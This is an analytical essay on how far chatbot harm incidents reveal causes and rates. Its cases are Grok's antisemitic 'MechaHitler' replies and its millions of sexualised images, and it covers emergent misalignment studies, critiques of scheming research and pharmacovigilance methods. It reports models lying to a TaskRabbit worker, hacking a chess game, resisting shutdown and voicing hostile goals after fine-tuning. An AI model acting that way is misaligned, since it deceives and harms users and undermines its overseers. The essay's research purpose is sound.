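Users can tag Grok in a post on X, and it replies in public. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes Grok's replies to users on 8 July 2025 about a troll account with a Jewish surname. When asked which historical figure would be best suited to dealing with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. In a later reply, it approved of rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character.

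Several explanations for Grok's posts soon appeared. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Others pointed to a line that xAI had added to Grok's public system prompt the previous weekend, which told it not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted the line after the posts. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely cause than that line. Grok's own output included another explanation, that the posts were an error from "an earlier model iteration".

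The company's full account, posted a few days later, contradicted Grok's version. According to xAI, an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July had caused old code to add outdated instructions to the model's usual ones. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 PM, some 16 hours after the update. They then ran ablations, removing or changing one part of the system at a time to see what difference it made. They blamed three instructions: to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post, and to reply like a human and keep it engaging. xAI said that together these led Grok to echo hateful posts from earlier in a thread when it should have refused.

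xAI says it reached this causal claim through the right kind of experiment, but outsiders could check only some of it.

| Part of the account | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Grok published the posts | The posts were public, and many people saved them before X deleted them |
| xAI switched Grok off that afternoon | Users could see roughly when replies stopped |
| An update the night before added outdated instructions | Nothing direct, because the code was private, though dated posts could show whether the problem began earlier |
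| Three instructions caused the behaviour | They could try the same wording on a Grok model, but not in the full system that ran on X |
| The underlying model was not the cause | Very little without access to the model and its training data |
| xAI changed the instructions afterwards | The company published the new system prompt |

xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an earlier episode in which it blamed an unauthorised change for Grok's unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. But if the July account is right, the published prompt did not show everything that the model was receiving. Anyone who had studied only the public file would have blamed the wrong line, or at least missed the others. The company's disclosure therefore added something that no outside analysis could have found.

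xAI also did not publish how often Grok produced hateful replies with all the instructions in place, or how far that rate fell when staff removed each one. These are the most useful numbers, because without them readers cannot tell whether an instruction xAI called "operative" caused nearly all the hateful replies or a tenth of them.

The explanation about tone also fits some posts better than others. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the antisemitic replies appeared without users prompting them. The historian Angus Johnston called the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok "easily falsified", according to a TechCrunch report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If a thread had no earlier hateful posts, it would be hard to explain a hateful reply as Grok echoing the thread, although the instruction about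 causing offence might explain it.

xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" goes further than its evidence. The ablations could show that Grok would have behaved better without those lines. They could not show that the model contributed nothing, because none of the lines mentioned Jews or Hitler. A model with better training might have responded to the same instructions with rude jokes about politicians. To find out, xAI would have had to give the identical instructions and threads to several other models. Messing may have been partly right after all, since instructions can trigger a weakness that training left in place.

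The next version of Grok showed that the same words can have a different cause. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" story about an earlier version's failure. Willison also points to the resulting change in the public prompt. Someone who saw only the two screenshots could reasonably have concluded that a Nazi character had survived inside the model.

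### Can training give a model a hostile character?

Experiments on "emergent misalignment" show that training can produce something close to a hostile character. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The examples contained no threats or talk of harming people. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

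On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some recommended violence or dangerous acts, and others said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions the researchers fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a better guide to the general effect. Both rates cover all misaligned answers, so the rate of violent ones was lower.

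The control groups make the experiment much more informative than a collection of screenshots. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but with examples in which the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and it almost never gave misaligned answers. Since the code was identical, the difference must have come from the context, perhaps because the original examples suggested an assistant that was willing to harm its users. A third model, trained to comply with harmful requests, also gave few misaligned answers to the open questions, which suggests that a model can lose its safeguards without becoming hostile.

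The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise. This complicates the test proposed above for Bing. If a small change to the context makes the threats disappear, that is usually evidence against a lasting disposition, but training can also create a lasting disposition that shows only when a specific cue is present.

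Later studies found the effect with other kinds of training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, many of which people can interpret. Several patterns became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The most important, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, was normally strongest when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. The researchers got more misaligned answers from the original model when they increased this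 feature's activity, and better answers from a misaligned model when they reduced it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored good behaviour.

These findings give the role-play account some support of a kind it lacked in 2023. A model seems to learn something like characters from its training text, and fine-tuning can make a bad character more likely to appear across unrelated subjects. The findings also support part of Hubinger's worry, because here the hostility came from training and did not need a user to provoke it.

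Experiments on emergent misalignment show that narrow training can cause hostile answers, but they do not establish what caused Bing's or Grok's. xAI attributed hostile answers from Grok to instructions, and a reader could not distinguish the two causes from the words alone. To attribute a public case to emergent misalignment, an investigator would need the model from before and after the suspected training, the training data, and a comparison model trained on different data. OpenAI had that kind of access to its own models. Looking for a toxic persona feature also requires access to the model's internals, which a screenshot does not provide.

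### The comparison with ape language

Researchers can over-interpret a model even when they have far better evidence than screenshots. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the UK AI Security Institute, makes this argument about studies of scheming in AI models. It compares them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new phrase she had composed, though she might have been signing about the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace began with similar hopes for another chimpanzee, Nim. But he recorded every interaction, and the recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously cueing Nim's signs. His results led funders to abandon the field.

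Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in work on AI. In a famous story from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to help with a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to him that it was blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. Von Hagen's question to Bing resembles the cues that Nim got from his trainers, because the question itself supplied the conflict and the choice.

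Summerfield and colleagues criticise studies for lacking controls. Many researchers give a model two conflicting goals in an alarming story, such as finishing a task and allowing itself to be shut down, and then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless subject, for example by telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If it wavers just as often over desserts, the resistance to shutdown may be ordinary confusion about instructions.

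Summerfield and colleagues object to words such as "pretend" and "willing" because they assume a mind with beliefs and intentions. In one study of cheating at chess, researchers counted a model's unexpected moves as possible attempts to hack the game because it might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also have been playing badly. Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's stronger evidence, that OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

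They do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they praise several studies, including Betley's, for testing carefully how far a harmful behaviour spreads. Betley's work shows that the field can meet much of their standard, since it states a hypothesis, compares treated models with controls, and reports rates.

Summerfield and colleagues also respond to one objection they expected from other researchers, that anecdotes are enough when the worst case is very bad because a single example proves that a behaviour can happen. They agree that anecdotes can reveal a danger, but reply that one example cannot show whether the behaviour is a stable tendency or a chance result. One authentic threat is enough to justify testing a model further, but even many selected threats cannot establish why the model made them.

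Another objection to comparing AI research with the ape-language studies is that AI improves much faster than chimpanzees do, so waiting for perfect studies could be dangerous. "Lessons from a Chimp" concedes this difference and accepts that early publication is sometimes justified, but says researchers have gone too far in favour of speed. The difference weakens the analogy considerably, because the chimpanzee Nim never got much better at language, while a weak or confused tendency in one model could become an effective one in its successor. It is therefore sensible to take precautions before the cause of a harmful output is clear, as long as nobody cites the precautions as proof of the cause.

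A third objection is that harmful behaviour is dangerous even if the model is only following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues agree that this creates a risk, but they consider it less serious because people can tell an obedient model what to do. That reply is weaker for public products. Grok was following instructions, by xAI's account, and the people who ran it didn't know it was receiving them. Controlled variation is still the way to find such a cause. The UK AI Security Institute later used it, replaying one of its own incidents with changed instructions.

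## How often do such outputs occur?

Even an investigator who has found the cause of a harmful output may have no idea how common it is. The number of reported cases is a poor guide, because it mixes three quantities:

reported cases = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

For a chatbot's replies about suicide, exposure is the number of conversations in which a user mentions suicide. The harm rate is the share of those conversations in which the chatbot gives a harmful reply, and the reporting probability is the chance that a harmful reply is reported publicly.

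Suppose a famous chatbot has 100 million relevant conversations a year and gives a harmful reply in one of every 100,000. If the press reports one in 100 of those replies, the public sees ten cases. Suppose a little-known companion app has 10 million conversations and gives a harmful reply in one of every 1,000, but only one in 5,000 of those replies becomes public, so the public sees two cases. The famous chatbot has five times as many public cases, although its rate of harmful replies per conversation is 100 times lower.

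Comparing counts from two years helps only if the reporting probability stays the same and so cancels out, but it often changes. One lawsuit can prompt reporters to look for similar stories. The fivefold rise in incidents found on X was hard to interpret for the same kind of reason. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which charts the AI Incident Database's contents, warns readers to treat trends in the charts as merely indicative.

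The formula also assumes that each case represents one harm, but in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a single entry covers about three million pictures.

Driverless cars show what better data would look like. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and the industry publishes estimates of miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while mileage rose from about 57 million to about 187 million. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The team had to extrapolate some of the mileage. Chatbots have no equivalent of either the crash count or the mileage estimate.

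### An estimate for conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues also estimated exposure and the total number of harmful conversations for one kind of chatbot failure, but not the reporting probability. They considered conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how many each year include a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them.

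The team began with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that 18% were American, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the result up to all chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly American chatbot users at the start and 243 million at the end. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The team applied that percentage to every chatbot in every week of both years, which gives about 50,000 relevant conversations a week in January 2024.

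They based the harm rate on OpenAI's test results for successive models. They assumed that 60% of relevant conversations produced harmful outputs until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They again applied the same assumption to every chatbot.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
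| Conversations that went wrong | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share that went wrong (harm rate) | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |
| Entries per million that went wrong | 0.8 | 3 | × 3.6 |

On these figures, the harm rate per conversation fell by roughly half, but the number of conversations tripled, so the total number of bad conversations grew. The sixfold rise in database entries gives the wrong impression of both trends because a bad conversation also became 3.6 times as likely to lead to an entry. Mengesha and colleagues did not calculate the 3.6 figure, and it is only illustrative because some entries cover many conversations.

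The annual totals also do not show that, with the team's inputs, bad conversations would have peaked at roughly 600,000 in July 2025 and fallen to about 130,000 in December, close to the January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period.

To express their uncertainty, they gave each total a range and simulated many combinations. Harm could plausibly be half or double the estimate, and exposure could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way. They call a trend "mitigating" if exposure grows while harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" if both grow. The simulations came out 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

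The 58.6% weight on "mitigating" understates how often the harm rate fell in the simulation. Calculating backwards from the published weights gives a fall in about 82% of the simulated outcomes and a rise in about 14%. The method subtracts the second figure from the first, divides the resulting 68% between the two verdicts in proportion to those figures, and calls the rest unclassifiable. This deliberately penalizes uncertainty about the direction of the trend. The result still depends on ranges that the team chose by rough judgment. If the estimate of harm could be off by a factor of five, the weight on "mitigating" would drop to about 26%.

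The biggest assumption is that OpenAI's figures apply to every chatbot. By May 2026, Google had released nothing comparable for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. Companion apps such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, so they may well behave worse than ChatGPT. There is also no reason to assume that rival products improved in the same months as OpenAI's. If they had not improved at all, the overall share of bad conversations would have fallen only to about 43%, and the 2025 total would have exceeded five million.

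### What OpenAI disclosed, and what it left out

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated that 0.15% of roughly 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people a week.

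These figures describe users and don't measure how often ChatGPT replied badly. The 0.15% includes anyone who mentioned a suicide plan and got an excellent reply. The weekly figure also can't be converted into a number of people per year, which could range from about 1.2 million, if the same people return every week, to more than 60 million, if they are different people each week.

OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut the rate of replies about self-harm that fell short of its standards by 65%, but it did not publish the rate before or after. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of those 1.2 million people had one relevant conversation a week, 42,000 of those conversations would still fall short in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

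In OpenAI's tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 complied with the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

That warning is a serious problem for the estimate by Mengesha and colleagues, which applies failure rates from such tests to ordinary conversations. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high, perhaps by a wide margin. A reply can also fall short of OpenAI's standards without encouraging self-harm. Other errors lower the totals, because the 0.15% covers only explicit signs and counts a user once a week however many conversations they have.

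The downward trend in the harm rate is more credible than the totals, though its size is doubtful. Clinicians who compared replies for OpenAI found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The estimate assumes a much larger fall of 87%, from 60% to 8%. If the harm rate had stayed at 60% through September and then dropped by 52%, the rate for 2025 would have been about 49%, and the total nearly six million.

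Measuring how often rare conversations occur is hard even with full access to the data. Suppose 5 in 10,000 messages really contain signs of suicidal thoughts, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. In 10,000 messages, it will flag about 4.5 correctly and 10 incorrectly, so the count of flags would be nearly three times the true number. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off but gives no error rates for its detector in the post. Human judgment also varies. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

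Outsiders cannot check any of this without a random sample of real conversations, or at least an independent audit of one, and neither is available. Privacy is a good reason not to publish people's conversations about suicide, but it does not explain why OpenAI published a percentage reduction without the rates used to calculate it.

Newer disclosures still do not show how often harmful replies occur in real use. OpenAI has since described tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In a later post about risks that emerge only over time, it reported that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without a new safety feature. The number of referrals the company makes to law enforcement does not measure this rate either, because it can rise with stricter rules as well as with more dangerous users.

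### A random sample of Grok's pictures

If a model's outputs are public, outsiders can measure the rate of harmful ones without the company's help. Grok posts its pictures on X, and in late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. Sexualised pictures are a different kind of harm from threats or gore, but the episode gave researchers a rare chance to take a random sample.

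The Center for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled 20,000 pictures from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days. It classified them with an AI tool and manual review, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled pictures (65%) were sexualised and 101 probably showed children. These rates imply that Grok posted about three million sexualised pictures over the 11 days, including about 23,000 that probably showed children.

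For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error on the 65% is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.7 percentage points. That puts the total between roughly 2.97 and 3.03 million. The estimate for children is much less precise because it depends on only 101 pictures, and its range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The margin covers only chance variation in sampling, not mistakes in classification or disagreement over what "sexualised" should mean. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the definition included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. The group did not look at the prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of invented ones. The OECD's entry nevertheless calls all three million "non-consensual", which the sample could not establish.

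Other researchers got different percentages. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes how The New York Times analysed 525,000 pictures from the first week of January, using one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content. Journalists then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's pictures, or 1.8 million in nine days, were sexualised images of women. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that 53% of a separate sample of more than 20,000 pictures showed people in minimal clothing. Different definitions and dates probably explain most of the gap between 41% and 65%, which is far larger than any sampling error.

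These percentages come from an unusual period. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted 311,762 pictures in the nine days before Elon Musk shared one of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Many of the new users had come for this kind of picture. The 65% therefore reflects what people were asking for as well as what the safeguards let through, and it would badly overstate the risk to someone who asked for an innocuous picture.

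In *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026), AI Forensics sampled repeatedly and found that the share of pictures with people in minimal clothing fell from about half around New Year to under 10% by 13 and 14 January, after X had begun to restrict the feature.

A later study found a much lower rate, but it measured something narrower. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, including 51,477 in which Grok had generated a picture. They looked for conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person without that person's consent and Grok supplied it, and estimated the rate at between 2.94% and 3.05%. The earlier 65% figure also included pictures of invented people in swimsuits, so comparing the two figures directly would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

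The study also shows how much a rate depends on choices that the margin of error ignores:

- The AI model that first sorted the conversations flagged 2,643 of them, or 5.3%. After the researchers brought in human annotation, about 1,500 remained.
- The model could not retrieve the pictures for 1,436 conversations, possibly because users or X had deleted them. If all of those had been abusive, the rate would have been about 5.7%.
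- As a share of all Grok conversations, including those without pictures, the 1,500 make up only about 0.07%.

Fontana and colleagues reasonably call their sample "approximately random". Their accounts checked Grok's public replies at random times and usually collected about 20 conversations per visit, regardless of how many replies Grok was posting. The sample could therefore underrepresent a short burst of abuse.

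None of these samples covers Grok's separate app and website, where people can make pictures in private. This method also cannot be used for most chatbots, because their worst conversations usually take place where researchers cannot see them.

### Comparing incidents with usage

Without a random sample, researchers can still ask whether reported incidents are growing faster than use. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried this for the insurance industry in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They wanted a rate like deaths per vehicle mile, the standard measure of road safety, but had to use a much rougher comparison.

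They averaged four data series into an incident index and five into a usage index, setting each series to 1 in 2023 where data existed. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. By the formula above, though, reported cases divided by exposure equal the harm rate times the reporting probability, so a fall in either would lower the ratio.

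Trout and colleagues are candid about the weaknesses of their data:

| Series | Main biases |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database entries | Public attention raises the count, while routine failures go unreported |
| OpenAI's reports of complaints, moderation and child-abuse material | Better detection finds more violations; complaints may be duplicates; harms prevented count too |
| Anthropic's account bans and child-abuse reports | The same detection bias; no 2023 figures for bans, and an estimate for part of 2024 |
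| Lawsuits | Filings depend on the legal market, and an allegation is not a proven harm; mostly American |
| Users of ChatGPT and Gemini | Misses how heavily each person uses the product, and nearly all business use |
| Daily ChatGPT messages | No 2023 figure; covers one consumer product |
| Tokens processed | Models that reason at length inflate the total, as does AI in every Google search |
| Business spending on AI models (counted twice) | Leaves out companies' in-house models and ignores falling prices |

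Some of these biases make the improvement look too small. If OpenAI bans or blocks more abuse because its detection has improved, the incident index rises even though users may be safer. Underreporting makes the improvement look too large, and Trout and colleagues suspect that it is the stronger bias in the AI Incident Database. That seems very likely, because a handful of volunteers submit most of the database's entries and could not have recorded 19 times as many incidents when use grew 19-fold.

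The team tested the result by removing one series at a time. The 2025 ratio then ranged from 11% to 31% of its 2023 level, so no single series explains the fall. Removing two at a time still left a clear decline in 35 of 36 combinations. In the exception, removing the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits left only the companies' own reports, and the incident index rose to 145.8. The team attributes this to gaps in the 2023 data, which is surely right. But the exception also shows that the decline depends on keeping at least one of these two series. Both rely on journalists, volunteers or lawyers noticing a harm, and removing one series at a time cannot reveal a bias they share.

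The comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's combined measure of complaints, moderation and child-abuse reports grew 5.1-fold, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the measure fell by about 12% per message. The main index would have to fall by about 56% a year to drop 80% in two years. Better detection at OpenAI may account for part of the difference, but nobody outside the company can work out how much.

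The index also gives an invented refund policy the same weight as a death. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents have become more severe, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. Total harm could therefore grow faster than use even while the number of incidents per use falls.

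## How far should one case change a risk estimate?

Few people outside the AI companies can measure how often a chatbot produces harmful replies, so most have to reason from one or a few cases. A single verified case can disprove an absolute claim. If a company says that its chatbot cannot threaten a user, or that its safeguards always hold, one authentic threat proves the claim false, however many polite replies follow.

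An existence proof matters only if somebody doubted that the event could happen. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used public transcripts as "proofs of real-world existence" for deceptive behaviour that researchers had seen only in experiments. Critics had reasonably asked whether such behaviour would appear outside a laboratory, and a credible transcript shows that it does.

### What one report shows about the rate

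A single case is much weaker evidence about how often something happens. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations in a year, and 10% of its harmful replies become public. These numbers and the two failure rates in the table are invented.

| | Higher rate: one in a million | Lower rate: one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies in the year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Expected public reports | 100 | 1 |
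| Chance of at least one report | Almost 100% | 63% |

The bottom row comes from the usual formula for rare, independent events,

P(at least one report) = 1 − e^(−λ)

where λ is the expected number of reports. With 100 expected, at least one is practically certain. With one expected, the chance is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Here it is 1/0.63, or about 1.6. Multiplying a person's earlier odds by this ratio gives the odds they should hold now. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now put 61% on the higher one, so news of a genuine case barely helps to distinguish between rates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

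Someone who had thought that harmful replies might be impossible would learn more. Suppose they gave that possibility a 20% chance and each of the two rates 40%. The case rules out the first possibility, and their average estimate of the failure rate rises from 0.40 to 0.62 per million, an increase of about half. The case would not justify a tenfold increase, however horrible the reply was. A horrible reply might reasonably change their view of how bad a failure can be, but severity is a separate part of the risk.

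The same reply would be far stronger evidence if it came from a small test. Suppose testers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and found a threat. The chance of that is about 1% at the higher rate and 0.01% at the lower, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 100. A person who started at 50% should move to 99%. A public case is uninformative mainly because, with a billion attempts, even a very safe product will probably produce something awful.

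For the same reason, a clean result from a small test is weak reassurance. At the higher rate, 10,000 conversations would contain no failure 99% of the time, yet the product would still produce 1,000 failures a year. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating the probability, however small, that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, which allows forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers tested. A company that did this before launch would already have an estimate of how many bad replies to expect, so it would learn little from the first public case.

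### Why the number of reports matters more

Several independent reports distinguish the two rates much better than one. At the higher rate, all the events in this table are practically certain.

| Reports known so far | Chance at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio for the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| At least 2 | 26% | 3.8 |
| At least 3 | 8% | 12 |
| At least 5 | 0.4% | About 270 |

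"At least" is important here. If a thorough search found exactly one report, that would be overwhelming evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate should have produced about 100. The search would have to find at least 22 reports to favor the higher rate. So a reader needs to know whether a case is the only one a careful search found or just the one that reached the news.

All of this assumes that 10% of harmful replies become public. If the failure rate were the higher one but only one in 1,000 harmful replies became public, we would expect one report, the same as at the lower rate with 10% reporting, and we couldn't distinguish the two cases from the number of reports. Similarly, ten reports from a billion conversations could mean a failure rate of one in ten million with 10% reporting, or one in a million with 1% reporting.

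Ten genuine, separate reports support only one fairly safe conclusion, that at least ten failures occurred. Mengesha and colleagues likewise use incident databases as a lower bound on harm. The count alone gives no upper bound. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points out that the range of possible true values widens as the unreported share grows.

### What medicine does with case reports

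Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, because trials before a drug goes on sale are usually too small to detect its rarest side effects. A well-known early report is the Australian obstetrician William McBride's 1961 letter to The Lancet, *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities*. McBride wrote that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy had multiple severe abnormalities. He gave the normal rate of congenital abnormalities as about 1.5% and asked whether readers had seen similar cases.

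McBride had much more than one case behind his letter, which is now a popular example of what one observant person can discover. He could compare the rate of defects among exposed babies with the normal rate, while someone who posts a screenshot of a threat usually has neither figure. Evidence was also arriving from the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz. According to the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide*, he worked out which period of pregnancy carried the greatest risk and compared the frequency of the defect with what he would expect in the general population. Both doctors had warned the manufacturer. *The clinical case report* (Nissen and Wynn, 2014) notes that the company announced the drug's withdrawal two weeks before McBride's letter appeared, so the letter did not cause it.

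Doctors noticed thalidomide's effect because babies without limbs were almost unheard of. A drug that slightly increased a common complaint could have harmed as many people without any one doctor seeing a pattern. Public reports of chatbot failures probably miss bad advice for the same reason.

Most first reports of suspected drug side effects get no further study for years. Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, followed up 63 suspected side effects that five journals had first reported in 1997. By 2003, nobody had investigated 52 of them in any more detail, and controlled studies supported only three. Some of the other 60 may still be real, since researchers had never properly tested most of them, but the publication of a case is a poor guide to whether anyone later confirmed it.

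### Voluntary reports and publicity

Doctors and patients in many countries can report suspected drug side effects to a national database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. In the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 82% to 98%. 100 reports would mean about 560 cases if 82% went unreported, and 5,000 if 98% did. Medical researchers have studied reporting rates far more closely than AI researchers have, and their conversions from reports to cases could still easily be wrong by a factor of nine.

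*Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* (Caster, Norén and Edwards, 2014) shows how to calculate lower and upper limits on the risk of a side effect. The lower limit is the number of reports of the side effect divided by the number of people who took the drug. The upper limit is that same number of reports divided by the number of reports of any side effect from the drug. The upper limit is valid if people report this side effect at least as readily as other problems, and if patients have on average no more than one bad episode per course of treatment.

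They tested this on Pandemrix, a swine flu vaccine that researchers have linked to narcolepsy, a sleep disorder. In Finland, 688,566 people aged 4 to 19 received the vaccine. By mid-August 2010, the authorities had 177 reports about it in that age group, one of which mentioned narcolepsy. The lower limit on the risk was therefore one in 688,566, and the upper limit was one in 177. A later study found 46 cases, 46 times as many as had been reported, or about one in 15,000 people vaccinated. That rate fell within the limits, but the upper limit was almost 4,000 times the lower one.

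An AI company could apply the same calculation to its complaint records. If five in every 10,000 complaints about a chatbot concerned threats, and users were more likely to complain about threats than about other faults, threats would occur in at most 0.05% of conversations. The method assumes that every report describes a real episode and that no two reports describe the same one, neither of which is true of viral screenshots.

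Caster and colleagues ignored reports from after August 2010 because media attention can dramatically increase reporting. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, measured such an increase in New Zealand, where the government had moved patients to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Before any news coverage, the national centre received six reports of side effects a month. The average was about 26 during newspaper coverage and about 79 during television coverage, although the drug was the same throughout. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month.

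MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a symptom begin to feel it or blame the drug for it. News coverage can affect a chatbot's outputs in a different way, by changing what users type. After a story about a violent picture, some people try the prompt themselves, so the number of harmful outputs can rise along with the share that people report.

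*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that uses Google search data to separate real changes in risk from bursts of attention. This correction is sensible, but it could overcorrect, because a real surge in harm would also make people search more.

### Judging whether a case has a particular cause

Nissen and Wynn take the standard view that a single uncontrolled observation cannot establish cause. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that there are exceptions. For example, they say that if a stone in a patient's urinary tract consists almost entirely of the drug the patient was taking, no further study is needed to show that the drug can form stones, though other data would be needed to find out how often it does.

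A share link to a chatbot's threat is nearly conclusive evidence of where the words came from, but it doesn't show how often the model writes such things or what in the system made it do so.

For ordinary cases, doctors use graded criteria. The WHO-UMC system, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden developed with national drug-safety centres, has four main grades. The right-hand column below adapts them to the claim that one line in a system prompt caused a chatbot's hateful replies.

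| Grade | For a drug and a symptom | For an instruction and hateful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the symptom, it responds plausibly when the patient stops the drug, and it is a specific, recognised effect; it returns on re-exposure if doctors need that proof | The replies begin when staff add the line, stop when they remove it and return when they restore it, with nothing else changed |
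| Probable | The timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely, and the response to stopping makes sense | The replies stop when staff remove the line, but nobody restores it to check |
| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but something else could also explain the symptom | Staff remove the line and make other changes at the same time |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible | The replies began before staff added the line |

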